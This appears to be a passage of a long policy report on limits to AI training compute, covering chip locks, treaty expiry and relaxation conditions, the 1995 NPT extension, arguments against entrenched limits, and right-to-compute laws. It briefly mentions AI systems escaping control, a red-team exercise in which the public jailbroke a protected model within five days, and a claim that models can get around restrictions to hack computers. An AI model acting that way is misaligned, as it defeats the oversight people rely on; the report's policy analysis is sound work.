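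The size of the group of chips would have to fit the training limit. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second and did useful work 40 per cent of the time, 128 chips would take about 226 days to reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, and more than six years to reach 10²⁵.

### How ready the hardware is

Scher and Thiergart thought the data limits would probably need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access for inspectors. They estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In February 2026, Patell and Guest cited a more cautious estimate that the technology might still need "several years". Most of the verification methods Scher and Thiergart surveyed would also need years of research.

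Inspectors could already visit data centres, count chips and install cameras. Chips that report their own location would be less intrusive, but a government that extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. Scher and Thiergart expect the main threat to come from states with the resources to take chips apart in search of weaknesses.

Permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation, are a partial precedent. Patell and Guest take them as evidence that states can credibly lock important weapons, but the links restrain individuals, not the military as a whole. A government that accepted an AI lock with a foreign key holder would give up much more control.

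Placing chips abroad would require less new technology. A country could use its chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the country broke the agreement. The MIRI draft's exit clause would require a departing state to give up its chips, but under this arrangement the host would already have them. A powerful state might try to take them back by force, so the host would need to be able to destroy them quickly.

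### Coercion and failure

Chips have an advantage over money as a deposit. As AI becomes more valuable, a country loses more if it is cut off from computing, so the penalty for breaking the promise may grow with the gain. For the same reason, foreign control over chips becomes more dangerous. A government could threaten to shut down another country's data centres in a dispute over trade or territory, even if that country had respected the training limit. The threatened country might concede more if its banks, hospitals and armed forces relied heavily on AI.

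Sharing the keys among several parties would make such threats harder, but those parties could still form a bloc. A country could also keep some chips outside the system for essential services, if inspectors could confirm there were too few for a large training run.

A shared lock also creates a single point of failure. If every chip used the same design, an attacker who found one flaw could disable all the chips or remove their limits. Someone who stole enough keys could approve a forbidden run. Separate designs and keys would reduce the damage from any one attack but give inspectors more systems to check.

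An automatic penalty could also be triggered by a false alarm. Patell and Guest compare such a penalty to the "snapback" rule in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Once a participant reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany invoked the rule in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China rejected the move as invalid.

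A similar rule for chips could stop an accused country from blocking the penalty with a veto. But a rival might forge evidence to trigger the penalty, and a mistaken shut-off could cause serious harm before anyone corrected it. The parties could add a way to cancel the penalty, though a state powerful enough to break the limit might also be able to force the others to cancel it.

Governments could also build new chips without locks. Patell and Guest discuss extending an automatic penalty to any attempt to build systems outside it, but someone would have to detect the attempt. A government that feared a foreign shut-off would have a strong reason to hide a reserve of ordinary chips, so even a very good lock would depend on inspections.

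## The case for limits that end or loosen on stated conditions

A government that lets other countries hold the keys to its AI chips will want to know when it will get them back. Designers of treaties and hardware locks have written much more about how to make a limit hold than about how it should end.

Finke reports that some people see the lack of an agreed ending as a barrier to a treaty. A cap on AI training may deprive a country of new medicines, faster growth and military advantages, and its government may accept that loss for a foreseeable period but not forever.

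A built-in ending may also help a limit last. Governments may change their minds about AI quickly, and if a limit has no built-in ending, a government that thinks the danger has passed can get out only by withdrawing or cheating. If the limit ends when an agreed safety test is passed, a government that can see researchers getting closer to passing it has a reason to wait.

A relaxation condition is a stated condition that loosens or ends a limit once it is met. Finke expects a training cap to loosen in steps, with each condition raising the cap rather than removing it.

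Nobody has much experience with such conditions. Finke looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and none of them has a clause ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mainly cover states that want to leave before then.

### How Finke grades the conditions

Finke imagines that the NATO countries and China sign a cap on training compute like the one in the MIRI draft. In this scenario, no signatory can shut down another's chips. A country outside the agreement has fewer chips but could still try to catch up. The United States stays about seven months ahead of China. Governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, but they also expect it to raise economic growth considerably.

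Finke judges each condition by four criteria, listed here in descending order of weight. Accuracy means the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies try to satisfy it only on paper or opponents of AI try to block it. Preservation of sovereignty means a state keeps a plausible way out if its view of the risks changes. Verifiability means every party can tell whether the condition has been met, using evidence they all trust. Precedent means a similar condition has worked in an earlier treaty.

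Accuracy and verifiability often conflict. Anyone can check whether five years have passed, but AI may be no safer by then.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal by one state after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
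| A period without AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint worldwide project to develop AI | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | No grade | No grade | High | Medium |

Finke based these grades on qualitative judgement, without a survey or scoring formula, and some are debatable. For example, the text calls the precedent for having no relaxation condition low, but the table grades it medium. Finke grades the absence of incidents high for verifiability, but admits it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm.

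The result also depends on how much weight each criterion gets. If a high grade is worth 3 points, a medium grade 2 and a low grade 1, and all four criteria count equally, the fixed time limit comes first with 9 points and progress in preparedness gets 8. With weights that fit Finke's ranking (four for accuracy, three for sovereignty, two for verifiability and one for precedent), progress in preparedness leads with 23 points and the time limit gets 19.

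Finke uses "preparedness" to mean everything that lowers the risk, from research on controlling AI systems to plans for mass unemployment. That is hard to turn into a test. The parties could ask a council of experts how likely a catastrophe would be with and without the limit. But a government might disagree with the experts about which risks matter most, or might accept more risk than they would, and it would be reluctant to give up the right to decide.

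A narrower test could require a capable model that resists attempts to misuse it. In an experiment Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get a protected system to produce harmful answers. They often succeeded on some of the ten test cases, but nobody succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had relied on the closed test, the parties might have loosened the limit too early.

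Other tests would require a mathematical proof that a system cannot cause certain harms, or a full explanation of how it arrives at its answers. Either would be stronger evidence, but many developers treat such proofs as out of reach, and researchers have not agreed on how to judge whether an explanation is complete.

An absence of incidents is simpler to track. One database that Finke cites lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. But someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose, and a company that wanted to end it could hide one. A year without incidents from today's models would also be weak evidence about much larger ones.

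### Five years, with four months' notice to leave

Finke recommends imposing the cap immediately and choosing the test for loosening it later. The cap would run for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for loosening it, which would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The parties would then need to agree on those conditions. If they could not agree by the deadline, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

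The ozone treaties are the model. In 1985 governments were not certain enough to restrict particular chemicals, so the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer mainly committed them to research. The Montreal Protocol added binding restrictions two years later. Because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer, Finke would impose the restrictions at once and leave only the conditions for relaxing them to be decided later.

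This approach has no grade for accuracy, the criterion Finke ranks highest, because nobody can judge conditions that don't exist yet. Its value depends on whether five years of research would produce a better test than anyone could write today. That is plausible, partly because researchers would see how the cap affected their work. However, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that a five-year pause might not be long enough and recommends that governments prepare for a halt that could last decades.

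During the five years, a state could withdraw because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. Finke based the notice period on the time it takes to build a data centre. An outside country that had just acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit would still have to build a data centre to house them, and the signatories need to be free to train larger models by the time it finishes. Among planned one-gigawatt data centres, a size suited to frontier training, the fastest would take 12 months to build, but the fastest completed frontier facility took about four months, and Finke uses the shorter time. An earlier study of 86 international agreements found that most of those with notice periods required more than four months.

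The result depends on the size of the cap. Finke assumes a cap roughly equal to the computing power one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. The MIRI draft's cap is far lower, and 10,000 chips would exceed it in about three days. A country might install that many chips in an existing building in well under four months, so the signatories would need an even shorter notice period. The period could be longer if they could anticipate a rival's chip purchases and give notice earlier.

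A short notice period also leaves the remaining parties less time to respond than the 12 months in the MIRI draft. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside state could realistically develop frontier AI.

### Who declares the condition met

The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives these as broad agreement among scientists that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

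The letter does not specify who would decide when these conditions are met. A survey could measure scientific consensus, but the result would depend on who was surveyed. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, while about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Surveying only the company researchers would mean relying on people with a financial interest in the answer, while surveying everyone at the conferences would include many who have never worked on the safety of large models.

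Public support is easier to measure, but also easier to influence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports that 64 per cent agreed with the letter's position in the sponsors' own polling, and 5 per cent supported the status quo. A pollster can change such figures by changing the question, and companies could advertise heavily before a vote. The letter also does not specify which countries' citizens must agree. A legislature that copied its wording into a law would have to supply such details, though an open letter can omit them.

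Scher and colleagues suggest more detailed conditions for ending the halt they propose. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would need to have succeeded consistently for years, and experts would have to agree that its methods work for superintelligence. The world would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Governments might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

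These conditions appear in the paper that presents the draft, not in the draft's articles. The Executive Council would decide whether to lift the halt, and the United States and China would both have to agree. Other parties could attend a review conference every three years but would have no vote. A company that wanted the limit lifted would have to persuade two rival governments. But either government could also block the lifting of a limit that was no longer needed, perhaps because the other would gain more from it.

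Under Finke's plan, the new organisation would propose the conditions and decide whether developers had met them. Many people qualified to work there would come from AI companies and might hope to return. Other officials might want the limit to continue because their jobs depended on it. The parties could reject conditions that seemed too lax or too strict, but a government could also reject reasonable ones and wait for the deadline.

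### If the parties disagree at the deadline

Whether that tactic works depends on what happens by default if the parties agree on nothing. Under the MIRI draft, the limit continues, but under Finke's plan, the agreement ends after five years unless the parties accept new conditions or agree to an extension. A single government may therefore be able to end it by refusing both.

If all 32 NATO members and China signed, an extension might need 33 governments to agree. If each had an independent 3 per cent chance of refusing, the chance of all 33 accepting would be only about 37 per cent. Allies would coordinate, so the real odds could be better, but either the United States or China could still end the agreement by refusing to extend it. Finke suggests that the treaty could let a smaller group of signatories approve the next phase if unanimity seemed too unlikely.

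A limit that continues by default protects better against a catastrophe, but it removes some of the reassurance that made a temporary limit easier to sign, because a government could be bound for much longer than it expected.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995

Governments faced this problem with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which all members except five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty entered into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years.

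The draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty under discussion in 1967 had unlimited duration, and several American allies objected. Italy's delegate said that "it is not the lot of man to pledge eternity" and warned that such a promise could weaken the treaty, according to the records of the ENDC, the Geneva committee that negotiated it. The West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, also opposed unlimited duration, according to a 1967 telegram from the US Embassy in Bonn. Italy proposed letting members leave after five years for any reason. American officials replied that this would not be a stable basis for commitment, according to a document published by the National Security Archive.

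The negotiators settled on 25 years. Even that was too long for Australia's prime minister, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*. Italy, West Germany and Australia all joined in the 1970s. The time limit may have helped persuade them, but West Germany had also received special American assurances, so it is hard to know how much difference the limit made.

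Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required the parties to meet after 25 years and decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". Some developing countries claimed that the treaty would expire automatically in 1995. Graham, an American arms-control lawyer, answered that the parties could only choose among forms of extension. But Article X did not specify what would happen if no form of extension won a majority.

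The treaty had 178 parties by then, so an extension needed 90 votes, and staying away would have had the same effect as voting no. Canada's proposal for indefinite extension had 111 sponsors. Mexico proposed an indefinite extension with added measures, and Indonesia and 13 other states wanted renewable 25-year periods.

According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, supporters of indefinite extension could probably have won a vote, but many delegates thought a bare majority would be too weak politically. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided, also feared that a public split would damage the treaty. The two sides negotiated a package instead, as he describes in UNIDIR's *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT*. On 11 May 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. It also adopted principles on disarmament, a stronger review process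 and a resolution on the Middle East that Arab states had demanded.

Only the extension was legally binding. Malaysia's delegate complained that it gave the nuclear powers "a carte blanche" (United Nations, *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting*, 1995). He argued that extending the treaty for renewable 25-year periods would have kept it in force and given other members a legal basis to hold those powers to their promises.

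Later events partly support him. The nuclear test ban that helped secure the deal has still not entered into force, and the Middle East has no nuclear-free zone. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Previous Conferences* (2026) records that the 2015 review conference failed to agree on substance, and Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* reports the same of the 2026 conference. But the treaty is still in force, and an expert in PIR Center's *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension* (2025) argues that a single fixed-term extension would have been a "death sentence" for it.

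The NPT's history suggests that a limit can be easier to accept if its first term has an end date, and that a deadline gives weaker members a chance to bargain. But the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 is poor evidence that a temporary limit on AI would become permanent. The nuclear powers campaigned for the extension, and the treaty let them keep their weapons while forbidding others to acquire any. A training cap would restrict the United States and China most, so the strongest states might campaign to end it at its deadline.

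An AI treaty could still borrow from Article X by letting the parties choose only how to extend it. It could also close the gap in that article by keeping the existing cap in force until they decide.

### Preparing for the expiry date

Critics of expiry dates argue that developers will spend the final years preparing, for example by buying chips, collecting data and planning large training runs, and that their investors will then press governments not to renew the limit. Finke accepts that this makes a fixed time limit less accurate and that the deadline would give lobbyists an obvious moment to act.

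If companies prepare for a limit to end, the size of training runs could jump suddenly when it does. Suppose the ceiling stayed at 10²⁴ FLOP for five years while companies built data centres for runs of 10²⁷ FLOP. On the day the limit lapsed, they could begin a run a thousand times larger than the old ceiling allowed. If the ceiling instead rose tenfold at the deadline and tenfold again in each of the next two years, officials could test the new models after each increase and stop raising it if they found a serious problem.

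A treaty could restrict the preparations, for instance by limiting how many chips each country may install, but Finke notes that such additions would make the agreement harder to enforce. The parties could also decide on renewal early, say in the third year of five, before companies had invested much expecting the treaty to expire. But they would then have two years' less evidence about the risks.

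Lobbying would continue even without an expiry date. The EU, for example, postponed part of its AI Act, which had no expiry date. A deadline helps lobbyists most when the limit lapses by default, because they then only need to block an agreement to renew it, rather than secure an agreement to end it.

Replacing the date with a safety test would give companies a reason to fund safety research, since passing the test would loosen the limit. But they would also look for the cheapest way to pass, so the parties could open the test to outsiders before relying on it, as the developers in Finke's example did.

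## The case against locking in any limit

Some opponents of locking in a limit on AI think governments should leave AI development alone and punish people who misuse it. Others would accept a pause, provided that a later majority could easily end it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) accepts that a pause of several years may be necessary but calls a permanent ban by one country too broad. He supports some regulation, and urged the US Senate in 2023 to create an AI agency.

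### Rules written in ignorance

People who draft a limit today have to describe systems that nobody has built yet. Their definition may restrict useful systems or miss dangerous ones, and a high repeal threshold makes either mistake hard to correct.

In an article in the libertarian magazine Reason on 19 November 2026, Del Schlangen argues that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act covers too much, because it forbids any system with even one "precursor" trait, meaning a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. One of the six listed traits is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, say in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. If they are right, the bill would outlaw systems that AI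 companies already run.

The bill's wording also leaves room for dispute about degree. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models did between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Lawyers could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research. A company that guessed wrong could be prosecuted, because the bill punishes reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

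A limit based on training compute is more likely to miss a dangerous model. ESM3, a protein-design model released in 2024, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold for the bill's pause. A later model of that kind might help someone design a toxin without coming near the threshold. The list of traits could cover such a model, but a list broad enough to do so could also cover models that design medicines.

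Supporters of the bill can answer that its reach may be deliberate, since the sponsors complain about today's models and may want to ban some of them. But the pause would let people keep using models that are already public, so the sponsors still need to explain why the list of traits goes further than the pause. Congress could also correct the list by an ordinary vote, because the bill does not entrench any of its provisions.

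A constitution or treaty could also leave the definition to a body that can revise it, or set an expiry date. Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which would let developers build more capable and autonomous systems once they had shown an independent authority, "with high assurance", that people could control them. He likes that it gives companies a standard to meet. But he thinks Sanders and Casar underestimate how hard it is to measure AI systems. Aguirre's authority would have the same difficulty.

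### Rivals outside the limit

President Trump made the argument from competition to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He said the United States "totally rejects" a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Gulf News, *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*). According to RedState's *Trump* (2026), he said that whoever wins in AI "wins", that the United States led China "by a lot", and that he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He also promised to watch the technology through the Justice Department and said that law enforcement could rein it in if necessary. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, has also argued that the country must not fall behind (Mint, *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*).

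Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, applies the argument to computer security. He writes that American companies need better models to defend against attacks, and that a domestic ban would stop them from improving their models while Chinese companies such as DeepSeek kept improving theirs.

Entrenchment makes this problem worse. A government bound by an ordinary statute can ask the legislature to lift the limit when a rival gets close. If the limit were in the US Constitution, lifting it would require an amendment. The fastest amendment so far, which lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, was ratified 100 days after Congress approved it and had hardly any opponents. MIRI estimates that a Chinese company could catch up about six months after the United States paused alone, so a disputed amendment would probably come too late.

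This is a strong argument against one country limiting itself alone, but it mostly doesn't apply to a treaty that binds both leading countries. Before the UN meeting, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, though neither the United States nor China signed. Xi Jinping had urged international cooperation in July and said that no single country should dominate AI, but he has not offered to stop training larger models.

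A national limit could also lapse if a country outside it came close to building a more dangerous system. Somebody would have to judge how close the rival was, and governments have judged rivals' progress badly before. In 1960 many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but it had only a handful, fewer than the United States. A president who wanted to end a limit on AI would have a reason to believe that a rival was close.

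The two sides also disagree about what winning would mean. Trump assumes that the country that builds the most powerful AI will control it. According to Common Dreams, Casar replied that superintelligence could kill countless people whether the "wrong humans" or a rogue AI wielded it. If the builder might lose control, building it first is worth much less, and could be worse than letting another country do so.

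### The cost of waiting

A limit on AI development may delay medical treatments and economic growth as well as disasters. Bryce Chinault of the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology, told New Hampshire legislators that biomedical research, manufacturing, energy and education all depend on affordable computing. Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026) quotes his testimony approvingly.

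Nobody knows how much harm a delay would do, but a rough calculation shows why it could matter. About 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI could prevent 1 per cent of those deaths, each year of delay would result in about 600,000 more deaths.

A high repeal threshold lets a minority keep a limit in place. Under the US Constitution, any 13 states can block an amendment, and the 13 least populous have less than 5 per cent of the country's people. Some might defend the limit for profit, since a company that had trained a large model before the limit took effect would face fewer competitors while it lasted.

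Supporters can answer that a cap on the largest models would leave much of medical AI unaffected. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, took well under 10²² FLOP to train by common estimates. Even the MIRI draft would let a developer train a model of that size without permission. But ESM3's training compute was almost exactly at that draft's ceiling, so a strict cap would also restrict some specialised models.

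The possible loss of life from a catastrophe is also far larger. Suppose entrenchment kept a mistaken limit in place for ten extra years, and six million people died as a result. With eight billion people alive, a 0.075 per cent chance of human extinction carries the same expected loss. Entrenchment would therefore be expected to save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points.

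Opponents fairly object that estimates of the risk are largely guesswork, and that by this calculation even a tiny chance of extinction could justify almost any restriction on almost any technology. The calculation supports a limit only if there are already reasons to think the danger is real and that a limit would reduce it.

### Who gives permission

If building frontier AI requires approval, whoever grants it has great power. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a conservative critique, accepts that advanced AI could threaten freedom and security but raises concerns about the power of the new department that Sanders and Casar propose. A president could use the department's decisions to reward friendly companies and punish others. Marcus similarly warns that authoritarians could "play games with the rules".

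Locking in the limit would also protect the people who run it, because their critics could not replace them by majority vote. A majority that could replace the authorising body could appoint members who would approve whatever it wanted, so the limit will hold only if that body is hard to change too. Under the MIRI draft, for example, no majority of the other parties could remove the United States and China from the Executive Council.

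One way to reduce favouritism is to divide the power to approve systems. A limit could require approval from both a legislature and an independent regulator, give officials fixed terms that end in different years, and let a court review refusals. Each extra approval makes favouritism harder but also lets another body block a useful system. Even a ban with no exceptions would leave officials some discretion, because they would decide which systems it covered.

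Having no limit wouldn't prevent a monopoly either. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the General Assembly that power was passing from governments to "a handful of private corporations and individuals", according to Mint. If Trump is right that whoever wins in AI wins everything, a race would give the winner more power than a licensing office ever had. Voters can at least remove the president who appoints the regulators, but they can't vote on who runs Anthropic or OpenAI. This supports public control more strongly than it supports locking in a particular regulator so that later voters can't change it.

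### Whether one generation may bind the next

Thomas Jefferson held an older and more radical version of Elster's doubt that constitutions bind their own makers. He wrote to James Madison on 6 September 1789 that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", usufruct being the right to use property without damaging it. He calculated from French mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He concluded that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because its makers would no longer be a majority.

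Jefferson anticipated the objection that later generations could repeal whatever they disliked, and answered that repeal is no substitute for expiry because no form of government lets the majority get its way fairly and without obstruction. His point is stronger for a rule that takes a two-thirds vote to repeal. Advances in AI also make Jefferson's 19 years seem long. Legislators who adopted a limit in 2007 would have done so without having seen a modern chatbot, though most of them might still be alive.

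Madison replied in February 1790 that some burdens, such as the debt from the War of Independence, pay for things that later generations enjoy. He thought that letting laws expire regularly would unsettle property and encourage factions, and that people tacitly consent to laws they leave in place. But tacit consent is a poor defence of a supermajority rule, because if 60 per cent want to repeal a limit and the rule stops them, the limit's survival doesn't show that they agree with it.

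In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), the political theorist Stephen Holmes offers a better defence. He argues that constitutional rules give people powers as well as take them away, much as grammar lets people say things they otherwise couldn't. Voters can choose a government only because earlier generations settled how to run elections. A generation that inherits such rules can govern itself without first having to argue over how to make decisions.

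Holmes's argument fits some limits on AI better than others. A clause naming who must approve a dangerous system gives later majorities a way to decide together, instead of leaving the decision to whichever company moves first. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP only forbids something. Supporters could still defend the ceiling with Jefferson's word "usufruct", because a generation that built a system nobody could control would leave the next with fewer choices than any constitution could. That defence holds only if the danger is real, and it gives no reason to keep the ceiling once the danger has passed.

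### Laws that protect computing

Opponents of limits can use entrenchment too. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) says that state and local restrictions on the private ownership or lawful use of computing must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The protection covers hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning. The act's preamble cites economic growth and the need to keep an edge over "adversarial nations". Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). An earlier version would have required a way to shut down AI that controls critical infrastructure, but the final act requires only a risk management policy.

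Supporters in New Hampshire tried to go further by amending the state constitution. The New Hampshire General Court's *CACR 6* (2025) would have declared that the right of individuals to use computing resources "shall not be infringed" and barred laws that "unreasonably burden" it. A House committee voted 17 to 0 against the proposed amendment in November 2025, and the House killed it by voice vote on 7 January 2026, so it never went to voters (docket in New Hampshire General Court's *CACR6*, 2025).

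A weaker proposal, House Bill 1124, got further. This ordinary bill, which follows a model from the conservative American Legislative Exchange Council, passed the House in March 2026, according to Business NH Magazine's *‘Right to compute’ bill passes House while proposed data center precautions flop*. The Senate sent it for further study in May, according to the docket in New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026), so it did not become law. NetChoice, a technology trade group that supported the bill, explains in *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026) that it would have set a standard of strict scrutiny, the toughest test that American courts apply to a law.

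Suppose a state official banned training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and a developer sued under a right like Montana's. The state could probably persuade a court that preventing a catastrophe is a compelling interest, but it would have more trouble showing that the ban was necessary and narrowly tailored. The developer could argue that testing or reporting would be enough, and that the ban covered harmless large models and missed dangerous small ones. Criticism like Reason's would then be a legal argument for striking down the ban. The right would also reverse the burden of proof in Aguirre's wording, because the government would have to justify the restriction before the developer had to show that the system was safe.

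How far the right protected developers would depend on where legislators put it.

| Later action | Under Montana's statute | Under New Hampshire's amendment, had it passed |
|---|---|---|
| A city or state agency restricts computing | Courts can apply the strict test | Courts can decide whether the rule infringes the right |
| The state legislature limits training runs | It can override the act in the same bill | Courts can strike down the limit |
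| Congress limits training runs | Federal law prevails | Federal law prevails |
| The state removes the right | An ordinary law is enough | Three-fifths of each chamber and two-thirds of those voting in a referendum must agree |

Montana's act could have a stronger effect than the table shows. In the act's findings, the legislature claimed that the state constitution's protections for property and free expression already include a right to use computers. If the state's courts agreed, a later legislature could not override that right by statute. New Hampshire's amendment might have protected companies less than its supporters hoped, because it gave the right to "individuals", and judges would have had to decide whether a corporation could rely on it.

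If voters had approved the amendment in November, companies or residents could soon have used it to challenge in court many of the measures that New Hampshire legislators are now proposing. Legislators have already requested close to 20 bills on uses of AI, as well as others on large data centres, and Democrats will control the House in the coming session, according to Matherly (2026), in *New Hampshire legislators seek to regulate AI one issue at a time*. To put a repeal of the amendment before the voters, at least 240 of the 400 House members and 15 of the 24 senators would have had to support it, according to Ballotpedia's *New Hampshire Two-Thirds Vote Requirement for New Taxes Amendment (2026)* (2026). Ten senators could therefore have kept the right in place even if every other legislator wanted to repeal it.

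## Do higher thresholds make a limit last?

Limits that passed by large majorities and are still in force decades later are weak evidence that a two-thirds or three-quarters rule makes limits last. Only a widely supported limit can clear a high threshold, and such a limit would probably have lasted anyway.

Suppose half of all proposed limits are popular and last 30 years on average, while the other half are contested and last 10. A legislature that needs a simple majority passes both kinds, so its limits last 20 years on average. A legislature that needs two-thirds passes only the popular ones, so its limits last 30 on average. The higher threshold raises the average by screening out contested limits, without making any individual limit last longer.

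High thresholds can also look less effective than they are. Drafters have most reason to entrench a rule that they expect opponents to attack, as in Elster's example of a 51 per cent majority that requires 67 per cent for repeal. If such rules are repealed early, the threshold looks useless, even if they would have been repealed sooner without it.

The best evidence that a repeal threshold makes a limit last is a period when most of those voting wanted to end the limit but could not. Researchers who compare dozens of countries can rarely observe such periods, so they usually count constitutional amendments instead.

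### How often countries amend their constitutions

In *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment*, Lutz (1994) studied every amendment that the 50 American states had made to their constitutions since 1776 and checked the patterns against 32 national constitutions. He scored the difficulty of each amendment procedure and found that constitutions with harder procedures tended to have fewer amendments, while longer constitutions tended to have more. An equation using difficulty and length predicted amendment rates close to the actual ones.

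Scholars disagree, though, about how to measure the difficulty of amending a constitution. *The World’s Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, an essay by the legal scholar Richard Albert, compares several rankings. Lutz ranked the United States most difficult and New Zealand least, while the political scientist Astrid Lorenz ranked Belgium most difficult. Some rankings score the size of the majority required, and others count the bodies that must agree. Bulgaria requires three-quarters of a single chamber, while Ireland requires simple majorities in two chambers and a referendum, so Bulgaria looks stricter by the first method and Ireland by the second.

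Ginsburg and Melton's *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014) found that, across 790 past and present constitutions, features of the amendment procedure were "never statistically significant" as predictors of how often a country amended its constitution. A better predictor was what they call amendment culture, the shared attitudes about whether amending is desirable, whatever the amendment is about. They measured it by how often the country had amended its previous constitution.

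How often a country amended its constitution in the past depends partly on its rules at the time, and countries often keep those rules when they replace a constitution. Tsebelis (2021) therefore objects in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* that including the past rate hides some of the effect of the rules. The past rate also gives odd results for individual countries. For the United States, it comes from the Articles of Confederation, which lasted eight years and were never amended.

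Culture may still matter even if this is a poor way to measure it. Contiades and Fotiadou, in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016), report that the main obstacle to amendment in Greece is distrust between the parties. They also report that amendments normally play no part in Greek elections, although the required election between two parliaments should give voters a chance to judge them. Pasok refused to help the government reach 180 votes even on provisions Pasok liked, including the one on AI, which is consistent with distrust being the main obstacle.

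Tsebelis tested the rules again using 94 countries, nearly all of which scored well on a standard measure of democracy. He left out dictatorships because their rulers can ignore the constitution, so its amendment rule explains little. For each country, he added the vote shares an amendment needs in the elected bodies, plus an allowance for two chambers whose party makeup differs. Greece scores 1.10, which is three-fifths in one parliament plus a half in the next. Germany scores about 0.86. The average is 0.88 and the highest score is 1.51. On this measure, the model AI clause described earlier, which needs two-thirds in two successive legislatures, would score about 1.33.

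Countries with higher scores amended less often. The correlation, about −0.34, is unlikely to be due to chance, but differences in the rules account for only roughly 11 per cent of the variation in amendment rates. The countries also chose their own rules, so the study doesn't remove the selection problem.

Nearly all countries with strict amendment rules amended their constitutions rarely, while some countries with lenient rules amended often and others hardly ever. The difference was clearest for the amendments that experts on each country rated most important. This pattern may be more useful to a drafter than the average, because a strict rule seems to make stability more predictable, even though a limit may last just as long under a lenient one.

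Even a strict rule can become easier to satisfy when politics changes. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* recounts that Americans amended their constitution four times in less than a decade during the Progressive Era, a period of reform in the early twentieth century. One of those amendments established Prohibition. Some members of Congress thought amending had become too easy and tried to raise the threshold. Under the same rule, an amendment is now nearly impossible.

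### How long constitutions survive

A limit in a constitution also disappears if the country discards the whole document. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007) traced 792 constitutions from 1789 to 2006 and found that they lasted 17 years on average. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, reported that only half last longer than 19 years.

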